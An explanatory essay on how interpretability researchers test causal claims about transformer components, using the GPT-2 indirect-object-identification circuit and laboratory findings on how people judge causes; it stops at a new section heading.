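# How interpretability researchers decide that a model component caused a behavior

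## What it means to say that a component caused a behavior

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would help explain the safety problems of existing models and anticipate those of later ones. Researchers in the field typically make claims about causes, for example that one small part of a model copies a person's name from the start of a sentence to the end.

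Some interpretability work makes no causal claim. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, traced the word "mechanistic" to "causal mechanism", a function that turns some variables of a system (the causes) into others (the effects). They also found that many researchers now apply the word to any inspection of a model's internals. Because the word is used so broadly, readers have to check a paper's experiments to learn whether it tested a causal claim.

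### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any point, the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

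A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads work in parallel. Each head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another, and heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head's "attention" to a token is how strongly it draws on that token. The MLP is a block of simple units, or neurons, that processes each token's vector separately. Activations are the numbers that all these parts produce on a particular input.

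A component is any part of a model that a researcher can alter separately, such as a layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of many neurons' values). GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers number both from zero and write head 6 of layer 9 as head 9.6.

### Reading activations and changing them

Some methods only read activations. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner give an analogy in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If block letters were thrown into a pond, someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples,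 but that wouldn't be evidence that the pond represents the word.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large learned set. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), the method is attractive because researchers don't have to guess in advance which concepts a component encodes. The survey classes the method as correlational because it doesn't alter the model. Researchers can alter a feature afterwards, but that is a separate experiment.

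Other methods change activations and measure the effect. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. The choice of replacement affects what is removed. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant. Using an average over many similar sentences removes only the information that differs between them, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

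Activation patching is more targeted, and it needs two prompts. Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Now change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right ending becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. From there the experiment can go in two directions:

- **Noising** copies a component's activation from the changed prompt into the run on the original prompt, to see whether this breaks the good run.
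- **Denoising** copies a component's activation from the original prompt into the run on the changed prompt, to see whether this restores the original answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, interpret noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If component C gives the right output only when both A and B supply the right input, breaking either one breaks the output, so noising finds all three components. Restoring only A or only B does nothing because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of the two inputs, denoising finds all three components, but noising finds only C because breaking A or B alone leaves the other working. A researcher who patches in only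 one direction can therefore miss components that take part in the behavior.

The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find, because patching only identifies components that process the difference between the two prompts. With the pair above, a component that represents "a name comes next" would behave the same way in both runs, so patching would miss it however much the model depends on it.

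### The 26 heads behind "Mary"

Researchers call the task in the John and Mary sentence indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit in GPT-2 small that carries out this task, where a circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections. To their knowledge, it was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to reverse engineer a natural behavior of a language model. The task is still a common test bed, though later tests revised parts of the original account.

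Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The model could still produce another word, because the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model and task to study errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

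A person could solve these sentences in three steps: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that the circuit does roughly this. They found it by working backward from the output with path patching, a technique they introduced. Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, which is the whole change in output when the component is altered and later parts respond. Path patching isolates the direct effect. The researcher replaces one head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names and freezes every other head at its original value, so any change in the logits has not passed through another head.

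At the last token, only a few late heads had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the logit difference fall, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise. The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention they put on a name, the more they raised its score (a correlation above 0.81). In a separate test of whether these three heads copy names in general, the input name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named the three Name Mover Heads.

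Working backward, the researchers next looked for the heads that determine where the name movers attend. They found four using path patching. When they patched those four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In further experiments with altered sentences, they separated two signals in the four heads' output, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. In a third round of tracing, they found heads that act at the second "John" and detect the repetition.

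Since most types of head came in several copies, Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, an effect later called self-repair. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backups, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

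| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
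| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

### Three tests, and how the circuit did

Wang and colleagues set the circuit three tests, all of them based on the average logit difference.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. In this case the MLPs were left in place, and the circuit scored 0.46 below the whole model, reaching 87% of its score.

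The **completeness** test checks whether a circuit is missing parts. If a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. The test therefore removes the same additional set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and the two scores should stay close whichever set is removed. There are far too many sets to try them all, but random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. When the researchers instead built sets one head at a time to widen the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the test. These sets mixed heads from different groups, which made it hard to say what was missing.

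**Minimality** requires that, for each head, there is some set of other heads such that removing the head changes the score once that set has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient. The smallest changes were about 1% of the original logit difference, and a change in either direction counts. For example, removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11.

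Perhaps the most instructive result comes from a simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built with half as many heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it, even though it left out heads the model can fall back on. It did clearly worse than the full circuit on the easier completeness checks and about equally badly on the hard one.

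Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not explained the MLPs. Ablating every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. They also did not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. But their account led to a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. When they added a sentence with that second mention, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

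### Four claims in one word

Did the name movers cause the model to write "Mary"? The answer depends on which of four claims the word "caused" stands for.

The weakest claim is that altering the component changes the output. This is close to the interventionist view of causation, associated with the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner summarize it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. The name movers easily meet this condition.

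A stronger claim is that the component is necessary, meaning that the behavior fails without it. The name movers fit this claim poorly, since removing all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%. The S-inhibition heads look more necessary, because removing all four cut the circuit's score to 0.24. However, that test was run on the circuit alone, with the heads outside it already ablated, and the full model may have other components that can compensate.

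Someone may instead mean that the component is enough to produce the behavior. The three name movers are not enough, because they need the S-inhibition heads to direct them toward the right name. The full circuit is enough to produce 87% of the effect if the MLPs are left intact. Whether a component is enough always depends on what else stays in place. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a single late component can restore the whole behavior, because its activation already reflects what earlier components computed.

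The strongest claim is that the component is the only mechanism for the behavior. This is false for the name movers, because the backup heads can also produce the behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a paper can easily imply this claim by accident, by describing a circuit that works as "the" circuit.

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis combined two of these claims in a definition of causation that Mueller and colleagues take as a starting point. He held that an effect depends on a cause if it would occur given the cause and would not occur without it. By that standard the name movers barely count as a cause of "Mary", even though they add more to its score than any other heads on an ordinary run. This seems wrong, which is a reason not to treat "needed" as the real meaning of "caused". Lewis later widened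 his account to include influence on how or when an event happens, and a 5% drop might count as such influence.

Researchers also disagree about which experiment supports which claim. The documentation for the software tool *reward-lens* (2026) follows Heimersheim and Nanda in labeling noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency". Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view, in which a patching result, averaged over many prompts, shows that the intervention is sufficient to shift the output, while necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. Part of this dispute is about wording, because "sufficient to shift the output" is a much weaker condition than "sufficient to restore the behavior". Joshi and colleagues still recommend patching in both directions as a practical step.

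### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues base their stricter view on a ranking of causal questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sums up the ranking's three levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one.

Association, the lowest level, is about which variables tend to occur together. Suppose a probe predicts a sentence's sentiment from layer 12's activations with 92% accuracy. This is evidence that sentiment can be decoded from that layer, but it does not show that the layer computes sentiment.

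An intervention changes a component to see what happens to the model's behavior. Suppose a researcher patches head 9.6 with its activation from a prompt with the names swapped, and the output moves toward the other name. This shows that changing the head's activation changes the behavior under the conditions tested. It does not show that head 9.6 is the mechanism, or that the result holds for other kinds of sentences.

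A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have written "Rome" on that same run if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in"? According to Joshi and colleagues, answering this requires a model of everything that should stay fixed, which ordinary patching does not provide.

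This last point is debatable. Mueller and colleagues treat a network's computation graph as, by definition, its full causal graph. If that is right, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and directly observe what changes, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken the aspirin. But when the question is about a concept, such as "the location of the landmark", the difficulty remains, because the researcher must first show that the activation represents that concept and nothing else.

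In practice, people judge causal claims by cues, signs that they treat as evidence of causation whether or not they are reliable. Four cues matter most here, and the 2022 study has examples of each. The first is the size of the effect when a researcher ablates or patches a component, which is how researchers first noticed the name movers. The second is position and timing. The name movers are in late layers, close to the output, and researchers can also look at when in training a component appears. The third is covariation, the tendency of two things to change together, such as the correlation between a head's attention to a name and that name's score. The fourth is narrative coherence, or how well the parts of an explanation form one understandable story. The study describes the 26 heads as carrying out a three-step procedure that a person could follow by hand, which may make the account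 easier to believe than its completeness scores warrant.

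## Laboratory experiments on how people judge causes

*From Covariation to Causation* (Cheng, 1997) begins with the philosopher David Hume's 18th-century point that our senses show us which events happen, and when and where, but not which events cause others. People have to infer causes from cues, and psychologists have spent decades testing which cues they use and how well they use them.

*Judging Probable Cause* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1986) lists cues that people use to judge causes: covariation, temporal order, closeness in time and space, and similarity between cause and effect. Einhorn and Hogarth regarded each cue as fallible and argued that good alternatives also weaken an explanation. In *Beyond covariation*, Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues (2007) added intervention and fit with prior knowledge. They also argued that people first form a hypothesis about the causal structure and then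 check it against statistics, and that the hypothesis affects how they process those statistics. If they are right, a weak cue can have a lasting influence just by suggesting the first hypothesis.

Many of these experiments tested undergraduates, and the tasks involved subjects such as rockets, vaccines and sports teams, not neural networks. Applying the results to interpretability researchers is an inference.

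### How often two things occur together

Suppose a possible cause c and an effect e are each either present or absent. The standard measure of how far they covary is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(e|c) − P(e|not c)

Here P(e|c) is the probability of the effect when the cause is present, and P(e|not c) is its probability when the cause is absent. If the effect occurs in 90% of cases with the cause and 60% of cases without it, ΔP is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

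Cheng argued that people who ask how strong a cause is want to know something else. In this example, 60% of cases would show the effect anyway, so the cause can only make a visible difference in the other 40%. It produced the effect in 30 of those 40 percentage points, or three quarters of the cases where it had a chance to. Cheng called this quantity causal power:

causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(e|not c)) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

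The formula follows from the assumption that c and the other causes work independently. Let b be the probability that the other causes produce the effect, and q the probability that c does. The effect is absent only when both fail, so P(e|c) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − q), and solving for q gives the formula. A cause that raises the probability of the effect from 0 to 0.3 has the same ΔP as the cause in the example, but its power is only 0.3.

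For causes that prevent an effect, the calculation divides the size of the drop by P(e|not c). Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in a later article also titled *From Covariation to Causation*, give the example of two headache drugs, each tested on eight patients against eight on a placebo. Headaches fall from eight patients to six with the first drug, and from four to two with the second. ΔP is −0.25 both times, but the first drug prevented two headaches out of eight and the second prevented two out of four, so the second has twice the power.

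Buehner and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. They asked 57 psychology students to judge how well various vaccines prevent a disease, and another 52 to judge how strongly various rays make viruses mutate. Each student worked through 15 invented studies and rated the possible cause in each from 0 to 100. Each study had 16 records, eight with the possible cause and eight without. Across the studies, the researchers varied how common the effect was without the cause while keeping ΔP the same, because ΔP and causal power give different answers in such cases.

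The ratings did not always fit the theory, which started a dispute. In one mismatch, called the outcome-density bias, people rate a cause as stronger when the effect is common, even if the effect is just as common without the cause. Buehner and colleagues concluded from further tests that such mismatches came from students misperceiving the records, or from other artifacts of the procedure, and not from the way people reason about causes. There is little doubt that the bias exists. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (Shankar, Byrom and colleagues, 2024) describes it as typical in studies where people learn from a series of cases. For anyone relying on such judgments, it may not matter much whether the error arises in perceiving the data or in reasoning from it.

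Some data cannot support any judgment about cause, and people often recognize this. Cheng describes an allergy test in which a doctor scratched a grid on Cheng's back and put different foods on some of the scratches. Hives appeared on every scratch, including those with no food, because Cheng was allergic to scratching. ΔP was zero for every food, but the doctor could not conclude that all the foods were harmless. The formula for causal power gives 0/0 in this case, which is undefined. According to Cheng, people in experiments of this kind say they are uncertain if they are given that option, and otherwise give a rating about midway between "cause" and "not a cause".

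Something similar happens in the circuit for "Mary", where ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Correcting that figure with Cheng's formula would be wrong because the formula requires the other causes to work independently of the candidate, and the backup heads contribute more once the name movers are gone.

Two events can also covary without one causing the other. Cheng's example is a rooster that crows before every sunrise. *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1992) discusses a barometer that falls before a storm. One remedy is to look separately at days when the air pressure dropped and days when it didn't. If the barometer reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm within either group, it isn't a cause.

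Cheng and Novick argue that people compute covariation over a selected set of events, called the focal set. Asked why a forest burned, people compare the day of the fire with other days in the forest. Lightning varies across those days, so people call it the cause. Oxygen was present on all of them, so it can't covary with fire, and people call it an enabling condition. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of part of its process, the same people would name oxygen as the cause of a fire.

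The two prompts in activation patching are also a focal set, meaning the set of cases being compared. A component that behaves the same way on both prompts is like the oxygen in a fire. The model's behavior may depend on it, but patching it between the prompts won't identify it as a cause because it doesn't differ between them.

People can reasonably rely on covariation when the other causes stay constant and the comparison covers the cases that the claim is about. The effect must also have room to change, because a test cannot show whether something produces an effect that always occurs anyway, or prevents one that never occurs.

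### Order and delay

An effect can't come before its cause, so the order of events can rule out some explanations. People often go further and treat the order as evidence of what caused what.

In a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and Sloman, described in *Time in Causal Structure Learning* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018), participants watched a virus spread through a computer network several times and tried to work out how the computers were connected. Sometimes the order in which the computers showed signs of infection pointed to different connections than did which computers became infected together. Participants preferred the connections that matched the order. *The order of things* (2014) cites the same experiment as evidence that people follow temporal order even when it conflicts with the results of interventions.

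In studies that Bramley and colleagues review, participants often kept using the timing of events to judge causes after researchers told them to ignore it. Rottman and Keil (2012) similarly found in seven experiments that when one variable changed and another then differed from its previous value, people inferred that the first had caused the second. They did so even when the cover story said that each measurement came from a different amoeba, so the "previous value" belonged to another organism.

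This habit is partly sound. Bramley and colleagues built a statistical model of a learner who knows only the order of events. To see how it works, suppose a device has three parts, A, B and E, and that B and E always activate once A does. In a chain, A triggers B and B triggers E, so the order is always A, B, E. In a fork, A triggers B and E separately, so B may activate before E, after E, or at the same time. If these three possibilities are equally likely, a fork produces the order A, B, E a third of the time. If a chain and a fork were equally likely beforehand, seeing that order once therefore makes a chain three times as likely as a fork. But a fork is still possible, so it is a mistake to treat the order as proof of a chain.

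The exact delays between events can help distinguish a chain from a fork. In a chain, the third event tends to be late whenever the second is, whereas in a fork the delays are independent. Bramley and colleagues ran four experiments. In two of them, the events always came in the same order, so only the variation in the delays could separate the two structures, and people could still identify the right one. In the other two, a model that combined order with a preference for similar delays predicted people's judgments well.

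Closeness in time seems to be a weaker cue than order. Buehner and McGregor (2009), in *Contingency and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction*, tested this cue against covariation. Students watched four UFOs around a "stargate" and chose which one they would activate to open it. UFO A opened the gate more often than UFO B, but B worked faster. For example, A might succeed every time after a delay of two seconds, and B half the time after half a second. The other two UFOs had no effect.

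In the first experiment, with 99 students, A's delay ranged from half a second to two seconds. Most students chose A at every delay, although the majority shrank as the delay grew. In a second experiment, with 65 students and longer delays, students still preferred A at 2.5 seconds but not at longer delays. A later experiment included 93 students for whom A and B were equally reliable.

| Reliability | A's delay (B's was always 0.5 s) | Chose A | Chose B | Chose another |
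|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher | 2.5 s | 48 | 15 | 2 |
| A higher | 3.25 s | 34 | 27 | 4 |
| A higher | 4 s | 33 | 27 | 5 |
| Equal | 0.5 s | 47 | 38 | 8 |
| Equal | 1 s | 31 | 54 | 8 |
| Equal | 1.5 s | 28 | 59 | 6 |
| Equal | 2 s | 23 | 63 | 7 |

In these conditions, participants never chose the faster UFO over a more reliable one by a clear majority. Speed determined their choice only when the UFOs were equally reliable. The 2.5-second limit is probably specific to this task. Buehner and McGregor acknowledge that asking which UFO would best open the gate directs attention to reliability.

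A difference between the tasks may explain why people relied more on time order than on covariation in the virus experiment but not in this one. In the virus experiment, people had to work out which connections existed, and order is a natural guide to that. In the stargate experiment, people already knew that UFOs open gates and had to compare how well the UFOs did so. It seems plausible that people use order to decide what could have caused what, and covariation to decide how strongly, though neither experiment tested this directly.

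The delay that people find convincing also depends on how they think the cause works. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) reviews experiments in which a ball rolled down a ramp that participants could not see. When participants believed the ramp was shallow and the ball would roll slowly, a longer delay made them more confident that the ball had caused the effect. Beliefs about causes can even change the order people perceive. *Time Reordered* (Bechlivanidis and Lagnado) describes an experiment in which people watched an animation of three objects, one of which started to move before the object that seemed to push it. Many reported that the push came first. When asked to pick out the clip they had seen, participants preferred one with that order.

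Relying on the order of events makes sense when people notice events as they happen. But a computer may show symptoms long after a virus reached it. Closeness in time is useful when the mechanism is known to be fast, because a short gap leaves less time for another event to have caused the effect.

### Acting instead of watching

Observation often can't distinguish one causal structure from another, however much data there is. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues explain why in *Intervening in Time*. The same pattern of correlations can appear whether X affects Y and Y affects Z, Z affects Y and Y affects X, or Y affects both X and Z. Intervening on Y can tell these structures apart. If a person sets Y and X does not respond, Y is not a cause of X.

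*Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) tested whether people learn causal structure better by setting variables themselves than by watching. In the experiment, 33 students at Brown University imagined testing a rocket or developing a perfume. In the rocket version, high temperature caused high pressure 80% of the time, and high pressure caused a launch 80% of the time. Neither effect occurred without its cause. Each student did one task by watching 50 tests, and the other by running 50 tests and setting one variable in each. The student then chose among five possible causal structures.

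When students only watched, they overwhelmingly chose the wrong structure, in which temperature and pressure each affected the launch separately. When they intervened, they chose the correct chain most often, but their choices overall were not reliably different from guessing. Their probability estimates give clearer evidence that intervening helped. In the true chain, once the pressure is known, the temperature doesn't change the chance of a launch. After intervening, 19 of the 33 students gave estimates consistent with this, compared with eight after watching.

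In the first experiment of *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who intervened chose the right causal structure more often than those who did not. The next two experiments ruled out the explanation that intervening helped by giving people better information. The fourth supported the idea that people who intervene use timing as a cue, treating whatever changes just after they act as a probable effect of their action.

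This may also explain why the students who only watched the rocket tests did so badly. They saw temperature and pressure together, then clicked a button to see whether the rocket launched. That sequence resembles two separate causes followed by one effect. Lagnado and Sloman's 2004 result makes this explanation plausible, but the 2002 experiment did not test it.

The earlier experiment also revealed a mistake that intervening can cause. Pressure was never high at a low temperature unless a student had set it that way. But after intervening, students estimated the probability of high pressure at low temperature to be well above zero, close to how often they had seen the combination. They may have been counting their own actions as behavior of the rocket. Lagnado and Sloman note that students may simply have taken the question to be about how often the two had occurred together.

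Assuming that your action caused whatever changed after it is a good rule if nothing else is changing at the same time and the effect comes quickly. In everyday life, often neither condition holds. In *Intervening in Time*, Bramley and colleagues give the example of someone who tries a medicine several times, where an earlier dose may still be working and the illness may be changing on its own. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can rerun a model on the same prompt, so they don't have to wonder whether the output would have changed anyway. But they can't assume that the change came through the route they had in mind, because altering one attention head can alter everything after it.

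### Credit among several causes

People often want to single out one cause even when several events contributed to an outcome. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people go through the events in order, judge how much each one changed the probability of the outcome given what had already happened, and give the most credit to the event that changed it most.

Suppose two players toss coins and win if the coins match. The chance of winning is 50% before anyone tosses, and it is still 50% after the first coin lands heads. The second coin lands tails, and the chance drops to zero. On Spellman's account, people should blame the second player because the second toss changed the chance of winning, although both coins contributed equally to the mismatch. In a chain where each event makes the next almost certain, the first event changes the probability of the outcome most, so people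 should credit that event. Spellman found both patterns in four experiments with college students.

*When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) lists several problems with the proposal, although it explains a lot with one number. People prefer a deliberate human act to a physical event as the cause, even when both change the probability of the outcome equally. Another problem comes from a 2003 study by Mandel, in which someone takes a fatal dose of poison and then dies in a car crash. People name the crash as the cause of death, even though it barely changed the probability of death, which the poison had already made almost certain.

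Gerstenberg and Lagnado's own objection concerns events that happen too late to affect the outcome. They showed 41 people the results of 32 teams in an invented sport. Each team's three athletes performed one after another, each scoring from 0 to 10, and the team needed 15 points to qualify. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each athlete deserved. In some teams, the first two scores had already decided the result. For example, if the first two athletes each scored 1, the team could not qualify even if the third scored 10.

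Part of the result fits Spellman's account. When all three athletes had the same score and the first two had already settled the result, the third received about two points less blame for a loss than the others did, and almost three points less credit for a win. But the third athlete's score still mattered a great deal after the result was certain. People gave more credit and less blame for a high score than for a low one, which probability change alone cannot explain.

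Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also ask whether the contribution would have made a difference if things had gone somewhat differently. This is a sensible addition, and it closely resembles the minimality test for the "Mary" circuit, under which a head counted if removing it would matter once some other heads were gone. The weakness in both settings is that almost anything can make a difference under some imagined circumstances, so the answer depends on which circumstances are close enough to count.

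In five experiments with 5,507 participants, Henne and colleagues (2021) found that people tended to pick the later of two events as the cause when both were needed for the outcome, as when they say that the last basket won a basketball game. In cases of overdetermination, where each event was enough to produce the outcome by itself, people tended to pick the earlier one.

Henne and colleagues explain both patterns by proposing that people find it easier to imagine a recent event going differently than an earlier one. When both events were needed, imagining the last one away also removes the outcome, so the last event seems important. When either was enough, the outcome still happens without the last event, so that event seems unimportant and people credit the earlier one. To test this, the researchers asked participants to imagine a particular event going differently. The pattern weakened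 when participants were asked about the earlier event and strengthened when they were asked about the later one.

Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, applied the same idea to a harder case. Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package gets through. People's judgments of Anna and Clara change with the order in which the three act. Quillien and colleagues fitted a model in which people imagine many alternative versions of events and check how closely the outcome follows each person's action. They estimated that people leave the first event unchanged 92% of the time, the second 71% and the third 17%, and otherwise imagine that event afresh.

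The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.81 for a simpler model in which people are just biased toward naming recent events as causes. This difference is not decisive, because the correlations are based on eight averages, and the full model led by only about one and a half standard errors on a measure that penalizes complexity.

Whichever explanation is right, how easily someone can imagine an event going differently is a fact about the person, not the event. Crediting the later event is reasonable if the outcome was still open before it happened, but less so if the event stands out only because it came last.

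### Mechanisms and stories

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged events they knew little about. When they have some idea of how things work, they rely on it heavily. Ahn and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, found that people seek out information about mechanisms and prefer it to information about covariation. As Johnson and Ahn describe the research, participants who had to find out why John had an accident on Route 7 usually asked things like whether he was drunk. They seldom asked what a statistician would want to know, which is whether other people had also had accidents that night.

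Ahn and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether mechanisms are just a compact way to convey covariation. If John can't drive, for example, accidents are more likely when he is at the wheel. One group of participants rated how much covariation a mechanism such as "John does not know how to drive" implied. A second group received either the mechanism or a statement that expressed the same amount of covariation, such as that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. The second group was much more willing to blame John when given the mechanism.

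Mechanisms also change how people interpret data. In work that Johnson and Ahn review, a correlation influenced people more when a plausible mechanism connected the two events (cut brake lines and a car accident) than when none did (a flat tire and an engine that won't start). They also discuss a medical study in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for freezing. People may doubt this until they hear that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes an immune response that kills the virus. But a later double-blind trial with adults found no significant benefit from duct tape (Wenner et al., 2007), so a plausible mechanism can make a claim easier to believe even when later evidence doesn't support it.

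Believing that two effects share a mechanism can also mislead people. Johnson and Ahn describe experiments by Park and Sloman in which people learned that smoking causes both lung damage and blood vessel damage. When people already knew that someone smoked, they still judged lung damage more likely after hearing that the person had blood vessel damage. They did not do this for lung damage and financial trouble, which smoking causes in different ways. The inference is sensible if the two effects share an intermediate cause. In interpretability, giving several heads one name, such as "name movers", might encourage the same inference before anyone has shown that the heads work alike. No experiment in this literature tests that possibility.

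Cheng raises a general objection to relying on mechanisms. Unless people are born knowing a mechanism, they must have learned it from earlier evidence, and the mechanism is only as trustworthy as that evidence. People have a lifetime of evidence about car accidents, but researchers have only a few years of studies on attention heads, some of which later work has revised. A mechanism that "makes sense" for an attention head therefore deserves less confidence than one for a car accident.

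How well an explanation fits together as a story also affects whether people accept it. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie gave college students the evidence from a murder trial. Students received each side's evidence either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in witness order, as it came out in court. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defense's was. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how easily students could assemble it into a story.

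Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues wrote good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that mostly restated the finding. They added a logically irrelevant remark about brain scans to half the explanations. The remark made explanations more satisfying to 81 adults without special training, especially when the explanations were bad. It did the same for 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course. It did not make explanations more satisfying to 48 neuroscience experts, who found the good ones less satisfying when the remark was included.

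Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated the finding that irrelevant neuroscience text makes explanations more satisfying, and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences. People preferred explanations that contained irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. This is a concern for interpretability, which explains a model's behavior in terms of lower-level parts such as heads and neurons. The experiments suggest that people would find such detail satisfying whether or not it was relevant.

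Coherence is still useful for judging explanations. An explanation that contradicts itself is wrong somewhere, and a known mechanism can justify doubting a surprising correlation. But the fit between an explanation's parts supports it only if the parts have evidence of their own. The fit isn't evidence if a researcher chose the parts because they made a good story.

### From students to interpretability researchers

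Some of these lessons don't depend on who the participants were. A test can't detect a cause if the effect would occur anyway, and a factor that never varies can't covary with anything. Both points are matters of logic, so they apply to attention heads as well as vaccines.

There is less evidence about trained people, and it is somewhat mixed. Johnson and Ahn cite a 2004 study by Fugelsang and colleagues, in which both scientists and laypeople were more likely to discount data that contradicted their theory than data that agreed with it. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, however, irrelevant brain scans swayed students partway through a course but not experts. Expertise seems to help people notice when a technical detail is irrelevant to an explanation. But neuroscience is a much older field than mechanistic interpretability and has more settled knowledge to check an explanation against,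 so it isn't clear that experience with language models would help as much.

The students in Buehner and colleagues' experiment had to keep track of 16 records as they went by. An interpretability researcher can compute an average over thousands of prompts, which should remove many errors of perception and memory. Averaging does not remove errors in choosing what to compare or in deciding which result to call the cause.

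The findings about blame are probably the riskiest to apply to model components. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's first experiment, participants gave the last athlete less blame or credit when the result was already certain. This effect disappeared in a second experiment, which told 56 participants that the athletes did not know one another's scores. This suggests that people in the first experiment were partly excusing an athlete who had no reason to try. Attention heads don't choose how hard to try, so a preference that people show when judging teammates may weaken or vanish when they judge components.

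Interpretability researchers may give too much credit to components near the output because those come last, and they may accept a circuit more readily when it reads like a procedure a person could follow. Both ideas are conjectures, but the laboratory work makes them plausible enough to check. More direct evidence comes from what researchers write in their papers and from a few studies of people using interpretability tools.

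## What published papers and practitioners accept as evidence

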